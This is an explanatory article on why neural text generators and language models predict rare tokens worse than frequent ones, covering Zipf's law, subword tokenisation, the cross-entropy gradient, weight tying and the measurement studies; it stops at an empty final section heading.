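# Why neural text generators do worse on rare tokens than on frequent ones

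## Word frequencies, tokens and how a text generator is trained

A neural text generator is a program that writes text one token at a time, choosing each token from a fixed list called its vocabulary. A token is a whole word or part of a word. Machine translation systems, the language models behind chatbots and programs that draft radiology reports all work this way. They learn from large collections of human text, in which a few words appear very often and most appear rarely. As a result, they tend to predict common tokens well and rare tokens badly, and to use rare tokens too seldom. This tendency is called frequency bias.

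Neural translation systems can replace a rare word with a more frequent one. Nguyen and Chiang (2017), in *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a system on about 1.9 million words of English and their Uzbek counterparts. When it translated an Uzbek news sentence quoting the American scientist Anthony Fauci, it attributed the quotation to "James Chan". The system's three leading candidates for the surname were Chan, Fauci and Jenner, which all occur in the training data in connection with immunologists. But Chan occurs there more often than Fauci, and James more often than Anthony. Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura (2016), in *Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation*, reported a similar error in which their English–Japanese system translated "I come from Tunisia" into the Japanese for "I'm from Norway". Both outputs read fluently, so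 a reader without the source text would have no reason to doubt them.

These systems were small, but large language models also use a narrower range of rare words than people do. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) compared human and machine-written text in nine collections and found less variety of rare and specialised words in the machine-written text in all nine.

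### Zipf's law

Count every word in a long text and sort the words from most to least common. The word at rank $k$ will have a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$, so that the second word occurs about half as often as the first and the third about a third as often. This is Zipf's law. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf popularised it, but, as Linders and Louwerse (2022), in *Zipf's law revisited*, note, Jean-Baptiste Estoup had reported it earlier. With an exponent $s$, which is close to 1 for natural text, and $V$ distinct words, the share of the text that falls to rank $k$ is

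$$f(k) = \frac{k^{-s}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} j^{-s}}.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an exponent of exactly 1, the denominator is $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{50{,}000} \approx 11.40$, and the text divides as follows.

| Rank of the token | Share of the text | Occurrences of each token per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 46% | 87,700 down to 877 |
| 101 to 10,000 | 40% | 869 down to 8.8 |
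| 10,001 to 50,000 | 14% | 8.8 down to 1.75 |

Four fifths of the vocabulary makes up only a seventh of the text. The rarest token appears fewer than two times in a million tokens, so a corpus the size of Nguyen and Chiang's would contain it about three times. A corpus of a trillion tokens would contain it 1.75 million times, but its share of the text would be the same. More data therefore helps with a rare token's shortage of examples but not with its small share of them, which is a separate handicap.

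The tail also makes up too much of the text to ignore. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) contrasts language with a two-class problem in which 99% of the cases belong to one class. A model that fails on the minority class in that problem fails on only 1% of the data. In the example above, the tokens outside the top 100 together make up more than half of the text, although each accounts for less than 0.1% of it.

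Real text is about this lopsided. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, counted the words in two large web corpora and found that the 2,500 most common ones cover 74.4% of FineWeb-Edu and 75.5% of OpenWebText. The idealised example gives its top 2,500 tokens 74%. (Kim counted words, and the web has far more than 50,000 of them, so some of that agreement is luck.)

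Zipf's law holds only approximately. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 books, and one version passed a standard statistical test on just over 40% of them. Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, fitted a Zipf curve to English Wikipedia and found that the cumulative frequencies of the text and the curve differed by up to 15 percentage points, even within the top 10,000 ranks. The departures are largest among the most frequent and the rarest words. The most frequent words tend to occur more often than the curve predicts. Among very rare words, frequency falls faster with rank. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws are Determined by the Expansion into the Adjacent Possible* gives an exponent above two for these words, so doubling the rank cuts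 the frequency to less than a quarter. If anything, the table overstates how often the rarest words occur.

No natural boundary separates rare tokens from frequent ones, and researchers choose their own cut-offs. Arthur and colleagues counted a word as rare if it occurred fewer than eight times. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) used a cut-off of 1,026 occurrences to mark up a film review. A token that occurs 500 times is frequent by the first cut-off but rare by the second, so a result about "rare tokens" means little unless the cut-off is stated.

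### Subword tokens

Nguyen and Chiang's vocabulary consisted mostly of whole words, and included only those that occurred at least five times in the training data. Every other word became the same "unknown" symbol. Current language models avoid this by using subword tokens, and the usual way to find them is byte-pair encoding. It starts with a vocabulary of single characters, counts all adjacent pairs in the training text, merges the most common pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size chosen in advance. Suppose a text contains "the" ten times, "this" four times and "hat" once. The pair t–h occurs fourteen times, so "th" becomes a token. The pair th–e is then the most common, at ten, so "the" becomes one too. After these two merges, the most common word is a single token, "this" takes three tokens (th, i, s), and "hat" is still three separate letters. Large vocabularies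 also split less common words. The tokeniser that Pinto and colleagues built from film reviews has 32,005 tokens, and it cuts "vulnerable" into "v", "ulner" and "able".

A model with such a vocabulary can spell out nearly any rare word, but it still has rare tokens, because the frequencies of the pieces are also skewed. He, Zeng and Jiang (2025), in *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law*, plotted token frequency against rank for vocabularies of different sizes, using logarithmic axes, on which Zipf's law is a straight line. The fit to a line ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.69 with 2,000 tokens to 0.94 with 50,000. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, started from single characters and also found that the frequencies moved closer to Zipf's law with more merges. At the vocabulary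 sizes in common use, byte-pair encoding therefore largely reproduces the imbalance of word frequencies in the token frequencies.

### From context to probabilities

A translation system such as the one Arthur and colleagues used has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each word of the source sentence into a vector. The decoder writes the translation one token at a time. At each position, it uses an attention mechanism to compute a weight for every source word, takes the weighted average of the source vectors, and combines that average with a vector that represents the translation so far. The result is the hidden state, the single vector from which the system predicts the next token. A radiology-report generator has the same layout, with an image in place of the source sentence.

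A decoder-only language model has no separate encoder. It computes the hidden state from a single sequence, made up of the prompt and the text written so far. The network is now almost always a transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models. Many of the older experiments used recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. For frequency bias, the difference between encoder-decoder and decoder-only models is smaller than it looks. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) points out that the decoder of a translation system is itself a language model that conditions on the source sentence as well as on the preceding words.

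Both end in the same step. The last layer holds one vector $w_i$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary, the token's output embedding. Its dot product with the hidden state $h$, plus in some models a constant $b_i$, is the token's score, or logit:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i.$$

The softmax function turns all the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

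Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 0.4, its probability is $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as large, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

In the Uzbek sentence, the logits were 13.2 for Chan, 12.8 for Fauci and 10.7 for Jenner. The dot product depends on both the length and the direction of the output embedding. In Nguyen and Chiang's figures, the direction slightly favours Fauci, but Chan's vector is longer, which gives Chan the higher logit.

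### The loss and its gradient

Training runs the network over text that people have written, so the correct next token is available at every position. The cross-entropy loss at one position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token $c$. Putting in the softmax formula splits it into two terms:

$$L = -\ln p_c = -z_c + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Training lowers the average of this quantity over the whole text, and to do so it needs the slope of $L$ with respect to each logit. The term $-z_c$ contributes $-1$ for the correct token and nothing for any other. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_i$ again. So

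$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{if } i \text{ is the correct token,} \\ p_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Gradient descent moves against the slope of the loss, so it raises the logit of the correct token and lowers every other logit. The correct token's logit rises more when the model gave it a lower probability, and each other logit falls in proportion to the probability the model gave its token.

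Suppose the vocabulary contained only Chan, Fauci and Jenner (the real one had about 17,000 entries), and the sentence appeared in the training data with Fauci as the correct answer.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan | 13.2 | 0.57 | +0.57 |
| Fauci | 12.8 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| Jenner | 10.7 | 0.05 | +0.05 |

The loss is $-\ln 0.38 \approx 0.96$. The slopes always sum to zero, so a step that raises the correct token's logit lowers the other logits by the same total amount, and here nearly all of that decrease is in Chan's logit. If training could shift the logits directly by one full step, Fauci's would rise to 13.4 and Chan's would fall to 12.6, and the probability of Fauci would go from 0.38 to 0.66. Real training changes the logits only by changing the network's weights. The update to a token's output embedding is the slope for its logit multiplied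 by the hidden state.

In a million tokens of the Zipf example, the token at rank 50,000 is the correct answer about twice. At every other position, its logit is pushed down by an amount equal to the probability the model gives it there. For a model that fits the training text perfectly, these small downward pushes exactly offset the two large upward ones, so the token's average predicted probability over the text equals its actual frequency. The same holds for the most common token, so cross-entropy itself does not reward a model for overusing common words. Frequency bias must come from another source, such as the small number of examples, the path that training takes, the geometry of the output layer, or the rule that picks a token from the probabilities.

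### Perplexity

Researchers usually report the average loss as perplexity, which is its exponential; lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000. A model that ignored the context and gave each token its Zipf frequency would have an average loss of 7.56, or a perplexity of about 1,900, according to Berman and Stapleton's formula for the entropy of a Zipfian text. The 205-million-parameter transformer that Meister and Cotterell trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 23.5. Perplexities are comparable only between models that divide the text in the same way, because a word split into three tokens has three losses, while a word kept whole has one. Kim avoided this problem by adding up the losses of each word's pieces and comparing whole words.

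Perplexity is an awkward measure for studying rare tokens because it is computed from the average loss, which, as Kim writes it out, weights each token's mean loss by its frequency. Suppose a model in the Zipf example halved the probability it gives to the correct token whenever that token is among the 40,000 rarest. Its perplexity would rise by about 10%. The same change for the 100 most common tokens would raise it by 37%. A model can therefore get much worse on most of its vocabulary while its perplexity rises only slightly, and a small gain on common tokens is enough to offset that rise.

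### Weight tying

A language model uses an input embedding to represent a token when reading it and an output embedding to score the token when predicting it. Weight tying uses one matrix for both. Press and Wolf tested it in 2016 on a recurrent language model trained on newspaper text. Perplexity on the test set fell from 78.4 to 74.3, while the model shrank from 66 to 51 million parameters. In an English–French translation system, they also tied the encoder's embeddings, which cut the size from 168 to 80 million parameters without reducing translation quality.

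Tying changes how a rare token's embedding is trained. In an untied model, the input embedding changes only when the token occurs in the text being read, so a rare token's input vector stays close to its random starting point for a long time. The output embedding changes at every position, because the loss there depends on every token's logit. In a tied model, a single vector undergoes both kinds of change, and the output side dominates. Changes made to a rare token's vector during prediction therefore also affect how the model reads that token. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, a billion-parameter language model. After a linear alignment, the tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output embeddings and 0.53 with its input embeddings.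 They traced the difference to early training, when the gradients from the output layer are much larger than those from the input layer.

Most of the early experiments on rare tokens used small models, where tying saves the largest share of parameters. In Pythia, a family of research models, the embeddings make up 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter model and 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Small models still tend to use tying, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as examples. Most larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, do not. In the Qwen3 family, the 4-billion-parameter version is tied and the 8-billion-parameter version is not. A finding about the embeddings of a small tied model may therefore not apply to a large untied one.

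## How much worse models do on rare tokens

Researchers measure frequency bias by a model's perplexity on tokens of different frequencies, the number of distinct tokens it predicts, the mix of tokens in the text it writes, and the probabilities it gives to whole sentences. All four measures show a gap between rare and frequent tokens, but its size depends heavily on the measure, and even a perfect model would show a gap on some of them.

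### Perplexity by frequency group

Common tokens dominate average perplexity, and Dudy and Bedrick (2020) pointed out in *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?* that they dominate average accuracy too. They imagined a text in which every fifth word is "the". A model that always predicted "the" would be right 20% of the time, although it could predict no other word. They proposed sorting words by frequency and scoring each group separately.

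In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) did this for a model with the architecture of GPT-2 medium, a version of OpenAI's 2019 language model. It had 358 million parameters and a vocabulary of 44,256 tokens. They trained it from scratch on WikiText-103, about 103 million words of Wikipedia articles, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. They ranked the vocabulary by frequency in the training text and called the top 30% of tokens frequent, the next 50% medium and the last 20% rare. The results come from a single training run.

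| Group | Share of vocabulary | Perplexity | Distinct tokens predicted | Distinct tokens in the human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 30% | 13.3 | 9,107 | 10,844 |
| Medium | 50% | 146.5 | 3,945 | 7,146 |
| Rare | 20% | 438.7 | 91 | 300 |

Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct token. This model typically gave the correct token a probability of 1 in 13 when it was frequent and 1 in 439 when it was rare. The overall perplexity was 15.5, close to the 13 for frequent tokens. The four perplexities imply that medium and rare tokens, which are 70% of the vocabulary, make up at most about 6% of the test text.

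Overall perplexity can stay almost the same even when a model gets much worse at rare tokens. Yu and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 42 million parameters, whose perplexity was 814 on rare tokens and 20.77 overall. When they retrained it with the embeddings of the rare tokens frozen at their random starting values, perplexity on rare tokens rose to 3,018, but overall perplexity rose only to 20.78, because the model had become slightly better at frequent tokens. Average loss can even improve while loss on rare words gets worse. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim enlarged a model's vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens, and the average loss on OpenWebText fell from 3.37 to 3.12, although the loss on rare words increased.

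A similar gap appears in LLaDA, a diffusion language model that starts from masked text and fills in the tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA's average confidence on s1K, a small collection of reasoning problems, rose steadily with token frequency, from 0.68 for tokens with 10 to 100 occurrences to 0.88 for those with more than 100,000.

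Even a perfect model would do worse on rare tokens, so part of the 439 reflects English itself rather than a fault in the model. In the Zipf example with 50,000 tokens, a model that ignored the context but knew every token's frequency exactly would have a perplexity of 11.4 on the most common token and 570,000 on the rarest. Context narrows the gap, but a context that allows a rare word usually allows several common ones too, and a perfect model has to leave some probability for them. Measuring how much of the 439 is unavoidable would require the true probability of each token in each context, which nobody knows for human text.

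*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial text. A random process generated the text from 2,048 tokens with Zipf-like frequencies, and each token depended only on the one before it, so the correct probabilities were known. The experiment trained a small language model on 520,000 pairs of neighbouring tokens. It counted a token as rare if it was expected to appear less than once in twenty training batches. Under three common optimisers, the model typically gave rare tokens between a fifteenth and a tenth of the probability their frequency warranted. With a different value for one optimiser setting, the shortfall was too small to measure.

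### The number of distinct tokens

The last two columns of the table above concern variety. Yu and colleagues had the model predict each token of the test text from the human text before it, then compared the number of different tokens it predicted with the number in the text itself. The model reached 84% of the human variety among frequent tokens, 55% among medium ones and 30% among rare ones. When they let it continue an article about an Australian air force squadron, it wrote that the squadron "is responsible for air defence, air defence, and air defence" and carried on in the same way. The continuation contained only 15 different tokens.

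This count has two weaknesses. It includes only the model's top choice at each position, so a token that always has a 40% chance is never counted if another token has 50%. Even a perfect model would therefore fall short of the human number. The count also ignores whether predictions are correct, so a model that predicted rare tokens at random would score very well. Yu and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem while tuning their remedy. At some settings, the number of distinct tokens rose while perplexity got worse, which they attributed to tokens that did not belong in the text.

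Dudy and Bedrick avoid the second weakness by counting a word only if the model predicts it correctly at least once. They tested four well-known models from 2018 and 2019 after additional training on WikiText-103. They worked with whole words so that differences between tokenisers would not affect the results.

| Model | Perplexity | Correct predictions | Distinct words predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
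| GPT-2 | 34.8 | 35.6% | 26.6% |
| GPT | 37.9 | 29.4% | 16.0% |
| RoBERTa | 42.2 | 28.2% | 24.7% |
| BERT | 50.7 | 22.1% | 15.6% |

GPT beat RoBERTa on perplexity and, narrowly, on accuracy, but RoBERTa correctly predicted 50% more distinct words and did better than GPT in every frequency group. RoBERTa and BERT were trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides, so predicting from the left context alone puts them at a disadvantage. Even GPT-2, the best of the four models, correctly predicted only 50% of the words that occurred at least 1,000 times in the training text, 14% of those that occurred 100 to 999 times, and 7% of those that occurred 10 to 99 times.

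These percentages exaggerate the difference, because a common word gives the model more chances to predict it correctly. If a model has a 10% chance of predicting any given occurrence of a word, it has a 10% chance of getting a word right if the word occurs once in the test text, but an 88% chance of getting it right at least once if it occurs twenty times. Some of the drop from 50% to 7% would therefore appear even if the model were equally good at predicting every word.

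### The mix of tokens in generated text

In *F2-Softmax*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer with 69 million parameters and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens on WikiText-103. They gave it 50 tokens from the test set and had it write the next 100, building on its own output and drawing each token at random from its three most probable candidates. Frequent tokens appeared 34% more often than in the human text, and rare and very rare tokens appeared 40% less often.

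Choi and colleagues divide tokens into groups by share of the text, not by share of the vocabulary. Their frequent group is the most common tokens that together make up 40% of the training text, and their very rare group is the least common tokens that make up the last 10%. If token frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, the frequent group would contain just over 40 tokens and the very rare group about 20,000. Yu and colleagues' frequent group has more than 13,000. Nearly all the tokens that Choi and colleagues call rare, as opposed to very rare, would count as frequent in Yu and colleagues' study, so the two results mostly describe different parts of the vocabulary.

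The mix of tokens also depends on the rule for choosing them. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the same model used 6,230 different tokens when it always took the most probable candidate, 8,480 when it drew from the top three and 11,500 when it drew from the top twenty. The human text had 15,200. Widening the choice from three candidates to twenty closed almost half of the gap with the human text without any change to the model, so the 34% and 40% reflect both the model and a narrow sampling rule.

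A model can also produce rare tokens without having a good command of rare words. One of the sample texts continues a short biography of the actor Robert Boulter. Very rare tokens make up 6.7% of it, not far below their 10% share of the training text. But most of them are the first piece of Boulter's surname, which the model kept repeating from the prompt.

### Judging whole sentences

Another approach is to give the model two finished sentences and compare the probabilities it assigns them. The model generates nothing, so the sampling rule doesn't affect the result. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues, 2024) turned an existing grammar test, BLiMP, into a measure of frequency bias. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other is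 not, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability.

One of the pairs is "Grace's piano teachers are known" and "Grace's piano teachers are replied". The word "known" is correct here, but it is also about nine times as common as "replied" in the training data that Diehl Martinez and colleagues used. A model could pass this item merely by preferring common words. In other pairs, the same preference leads to the wrong answer, and the measure compares the two kinds of item:

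1. For each sentence in a pair, take the tokens that differ from the other sentence and average the logarithms of their training frequencies.
2. Subtract the ungrammatical sentence's average from the grammatical sentence's average.
3. Sort all pairs by this difference and set aside the middle third.
4. Subtract the model's accuracy on the bottom third, where the grammatical sentence has the rarer tokens, from its accuracy on the top third.

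A model that ignored frequency would have a bias of zero. Diehl Martinez and colleagues trained three standard architectures, including the 125-million-parameter OPT, on about 10 million words and found biases of up to 13.7 percentage points. A smaller model of their own had a bias of 9.8 points and an overall accuracy of 71.4%. The bias needs to be read together with the accuracy, because a model that guessed at random would get half of each third right and show no bias.

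*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which preferring common words gives no advantage. A large language model wrote pairs of sentences such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea", using two words of similar frequency. Swapping the two words makes both sentences wrong. The correct and incorrect pairs therefore contain the same words, and the tested model has to identify the correct sentences. Some words are so rare that the training text might not reveal their meaning, so Algayres and colleagues kept an item only if the large model could solve it after seeing a single sentence from that text in which an invented word replaced the rare one.

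They tested eight architectures with roughly 125 million parameters, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell, on average, from words that occur more than 512 times in the training text to the rarest group. Guessing would score 50% on the rarest group.

| Task | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
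|---|---|---|
| Choosing the word that fits the meaning | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Choosing the right form ("sleep" or "sleeping") | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Grammatical agreement | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| Average of the three | 20.8 | 16.3 |

When a word is rare, a model's grasp of its meaning suffers more than its grammar. Algayres and colleagues suggest that subword tokens may help with grammar, because a model can check agreement without knowing the noun if the plural "-s" is its own token. Accuracy stayed above chance even for words that occur only once in the training text. Among the rarest words, models trained on ten times as much text did better on words with the same number of occurrences, even though those words made up a smaller share of the text. A model's knowledge of a rare word therefore depends on the rest of its training text as well as on the examples of the word itself.

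The architectures also differed more on rare words than on common ones. In the meaning task, the gap between the best and worst models trained on 100 million words was 3.8 times as large for the rarest group of words as for the most frequent group. A benchmark of common words would miss most of that difference.

Dudy and Bedrick found a similar weakness in 2020 with a much smaller test. They took sentences such as "which dog has longer hair?" and replaced "dog" with "poodle" or "cat". A poodle is a dog, so a model should treat the poodle sentence as the closer paraphrase. When the word in the role of "poodle" was common, BERT chose correctly 40 times out of 50 and RoBERTa 39. When it was rare, they chose correctly only 14 and 11 times out of 50, well below the 25 expected from guessing. Apparently the models treated two common words as more alike than a common word and a rare one, whatever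 the words meant.

The training text of many current models is secret, so nobody outside the company can count how often a word occurs in it. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) indicates that general word-frequency lists are a workable substitute. It varies the frequency of the words in grammar-test sentences, as measured in an outside corpus. In every base model (one without later training as an assistant), the log-probability per word fell steadily as the words got rarer, by 2.58 on average from the most common group to the rarest. We would expect a fall even in a good model, but its regularity shows that the outside counts track what the models have learned.

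### Evidence from translation

Researchers can score a translation system by comparing its output with a human translation of the same sentence. The usual score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences the two translations share. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014) sorted test sentences by the average frequency rank of their words, divided them into groups, and computed BLEU for each group. The neural systems of the time had difficulty with sentences that contained many rare words.

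Raunak, Dalmia and colleagues (2020) used a similar design in *On Long-Tailed Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, with a 42-million-parameter German-to-English transformer. They divided 7,200 German sentences into thirds by the average training frequency of their tokens. BLEU was 38.6 for the third with the highest average frequency, 34.1 for the middle third and 33.0 for the lowest.

This is weaker evidence about rare tokens than it seems. The thirds had average frequencies of 78,000, 53,000 and 34,000, and averages of that size depend almost entirely on the very common tokens. If a ten-token sentence contained a token with 5 occurrences in place of one with 500, its average would fall by only about 50. The thirds mainly separate sentences with many function words and punctuation marks from sentences with few. (Diehl Martinez and colleagues average logarithms, which largely avoids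 this.)

Raunak and colleagues provide more direct evidence by analyzing individual tokens. They grouped tokens by frequency and computed each group's F-measure, which combines the share of the system's uses of a token that match the reference translation with the share of the reference's uses that the system reproduces. The F-measure was considerably lower for tokens that occur only a few times in the training text, both for whole words and for subword tokens. A correct synonym counts as an error, so the scores understate the system's absolute accuracy.

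*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that a neural German–English system using byte-pair encoding translated very infrequent words better than a phrase-based system of similar overall quality. Phrase-based systems, the older kind, assemble a translation from stored phrases.

Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, asked whether the problem comes from the model's probabilities or from how a translation system uses them. They used an English–French system trained on 35.5 million sentence pairs to translate 300,000 of its training sentences with both sampling and beam search, then compared the word frequencies with those of the human translations. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Beam search, the standard method in translation, here kept the five most probable partial translations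 at each step. The sampled translations had roughly the same word frequencies as the human ones, except for extremely rare words. Beam search used frequent words too often and rarer words too rarely.

They confirmed this by controlling the frequencies themselves. They chose ten words with 3,000 to 7,000 occurrences each, replaced every occurrence with one of two substitutes at a fixed rate, and trained a new model on the altered text. Since both substitutes stood for the same word, they differed only in frequency. Sampling reproduced the rate closely, whereas beam search overused the more common substitute. For words with thousands of examples, then, the model's probabilities were about right and the bias arose in the search, but for the very rarest words the probabilities themselves were off.

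The shortfall was larger with less data. Ott and colleagues repeated the comparison with an English–German system trained on a corpus about a hundred times smaller. In the group with the rarest words, beam search fell short of the human frequency by nearly 1.5%, compared with 0.4% for the English–French system. The median word in that group occurred 12 times in the small corpus and 2,552 times in the large one. The systems also differed in target language and overall quality, with BLEU scores of 21 for English–German and 41 for English–French, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference.

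## Whether frequent tokens are overfitted or rare tokens underfitted

Researchers often explain frequency bias by saying that models overfit frequent tokens. Wu, Huang and Huang (2023), in *Token Imbalance Adaptation for Radiology Report Generation*, use the phrase for report generators that fail to predict infrequent tokens. In statistics, overfitting has a narrower meaning: a model overfits when further training improves its fit to the training text but makes its predictions on new text worse. A generator can neglect rare tokens without doing that. The phrase can therefore stand for any of four claims:

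1. Rare tokens are harder to predict, even for a perfect model.
2. The model gives rare tokens less probability than their frequency warrants.
3. The model underfits rare tokens: training ends before it has learned all it could about them.
4. The model overfits frequent tokens: training continues past the point where the loss on them is lowest on held-out text, meaning text kept out of training.

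Rare tokens are harder to predict because of the nature of language, and no training method can change that. Overfitting on frequent tokens and underfitting on rare ones are faults, and their remedies can conflict. Longer training would reduce underfitting on rare tokens but worsen overfitting on frequent ones.

### What cross-entropy training rules out

Cross-entropy gives a perfectly fitted model no reason to overuse common tokens. If each logit includes an output bias $b_i$, the same holds for an imperfect model once training comes to rest. The bias simply adds to the logit, so the loss has the same slope for both: $p_i - y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 at positions where token $i$ is correct and 0 elsewhere. Averaged over the $N$ positions of the training text, this is

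$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(p_i^{(n)} - y_i^{(n)}\right) = \bar{p}_i - f_i,$$

where $\bar{p}_i$ is the average probability the model gives the token and $f_i$ is the token's share of the text. Gradient descent comes to rest only where every slope is zero, so at that point $\bar{p}_i = f_i$ for every token, rare or frequent. The rest of the network doesn't enter into the argument, which therefore holds for bad models as well as good ones.

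Suppose a token occurs 4 times in a text of 1,000 tokens, so that $f_i = 0.004$. Here are three models it might meet.

| Model | Probability given to the token | Average | Slope for the bias | Perplexity on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 everywhere | 0.004 | 0 | 250 |
| B | 0.2 at 20 positions, including the 4 correct ones, and almost 0 elsewhere | 0.004 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 0.1 at the same 20 positions and almost 0 elsewhere | 0.002 | −0.002 | 10 |

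Model C gives the token half the probability it should, and further training would raise the bias. Model A gives the token the right probability on average but predicts it far worse than Model C does, because Model A does not use the context. High perplexity on rare tokens therefore does not prove that a model gives them too little probability overall.

Some language models, such as the open OLMo 2 family, have no output biases. The slope for an output embedding is the average of $(p_i - y_i)h$. If all hidden states share a component of constant size, that component acts as a bias, and the token's average probability still equals its frequency $f_i$. Without such a component, the two may differ. Label smoothing, which is common in translation, also changes the average probability. It lowers the target for the correct token slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over the vocabulary. With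 smoothing of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the average probability settles at $0.9f_i + 0.1/30{,}000$. A token that makes up one millionth of the text would get an average probability of 4.2 millionths, so smoothing favours the rarest tokens.

If the loss is not the cause, several other causes are possible. Training may stop before it reaches the resting point, and some optimisers come to rest elsewhere. A network may lack the capacity to put a rare token's probability in the right contexts, as model A does. The averages may match on the training text but not on new text. Regularisation, which restrains the weights during training, may weaken the fit to rare tokens, and the rule that picks tokens during generation may favour common ones.

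Unfinished training alone can leave rare tokens with too little probability. For the same relative shortfall, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's bias term is proportional to the token's frequency, so a token one-tenth as common has a slope one-tenth as large. In the artificial-text experiment in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, gradient descent with momentum still left rare tokens with about 80% of the probability their frequency warranted after 20,000 steps, even though this method has no systematic error once it converges.

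### Capacity, training time and new text

Rare words take longer to learn and benefit more from a large model. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, followed Pythia models of eight sizes through training. They measured the loss on words from stories, newspaper editorials and other English texts, sorted into fifths by frequency. During the first 256 steps, or about half a billion tokens, models of every size learned mainly to predict frequent words. Size made little difference up to step 1,000. From step 2,000 the smaller models improved more slowly while the larger ones kept improving, and by the end of training the losses of small and large models differed most on the rarest words. The larger models also made more use of distant context. When Oh and colleagues cut the context to the last few dozen tokens or fewer, the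 loss on rare words rose more for the larger models than for the small ones.

*The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) also found that the link between a word's loss and its frequency was weaker in larger models. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the link was strongest after only 128 training steps.

Large models predict rare words too well to account for human reading times. People read a word more slowly when it is unexpected, and Oh and colleagues found that reading times estimated from larger models' predictions were too low for rare words. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) suggests this may be because models train on orders of magnitude more text than people encounter. A model can therefore underfit rare words compared with a larger model and still predict them better than a human reader does.

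A model can learn the probabilities of its training sentences and still underestimate those of new ones. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, tested this with an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 medium model on 1.5 million sentences and had it generate a new corpus, so they could compute every sentence's true probability. They then trained new models on a million of those sentences. After about five passes, a new GPT-2 medium gave the training sentences almost exactly their true probabilities, whether common or rare. It still underestimated the probabilities of unseen sentences, especially rare ones. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error but didn't remove it.

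The missing probability had gone to garbled sentences rather than common ones. LeBrun and colleagues made the garbled sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens. This is evidence against the idea that frequent material simply takes probability from rare material, but the experiment concerns sentences, and a sentence can be rare even if all its tokens are common. Rare sentences also tend to be long, so small errors on each token add up. And any imperfect model will, on average, underestimate the log-probability of sentences drawn from the true distribution. The contrast between training sentences and new ones is more informative.

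### When each group of tokens fits best

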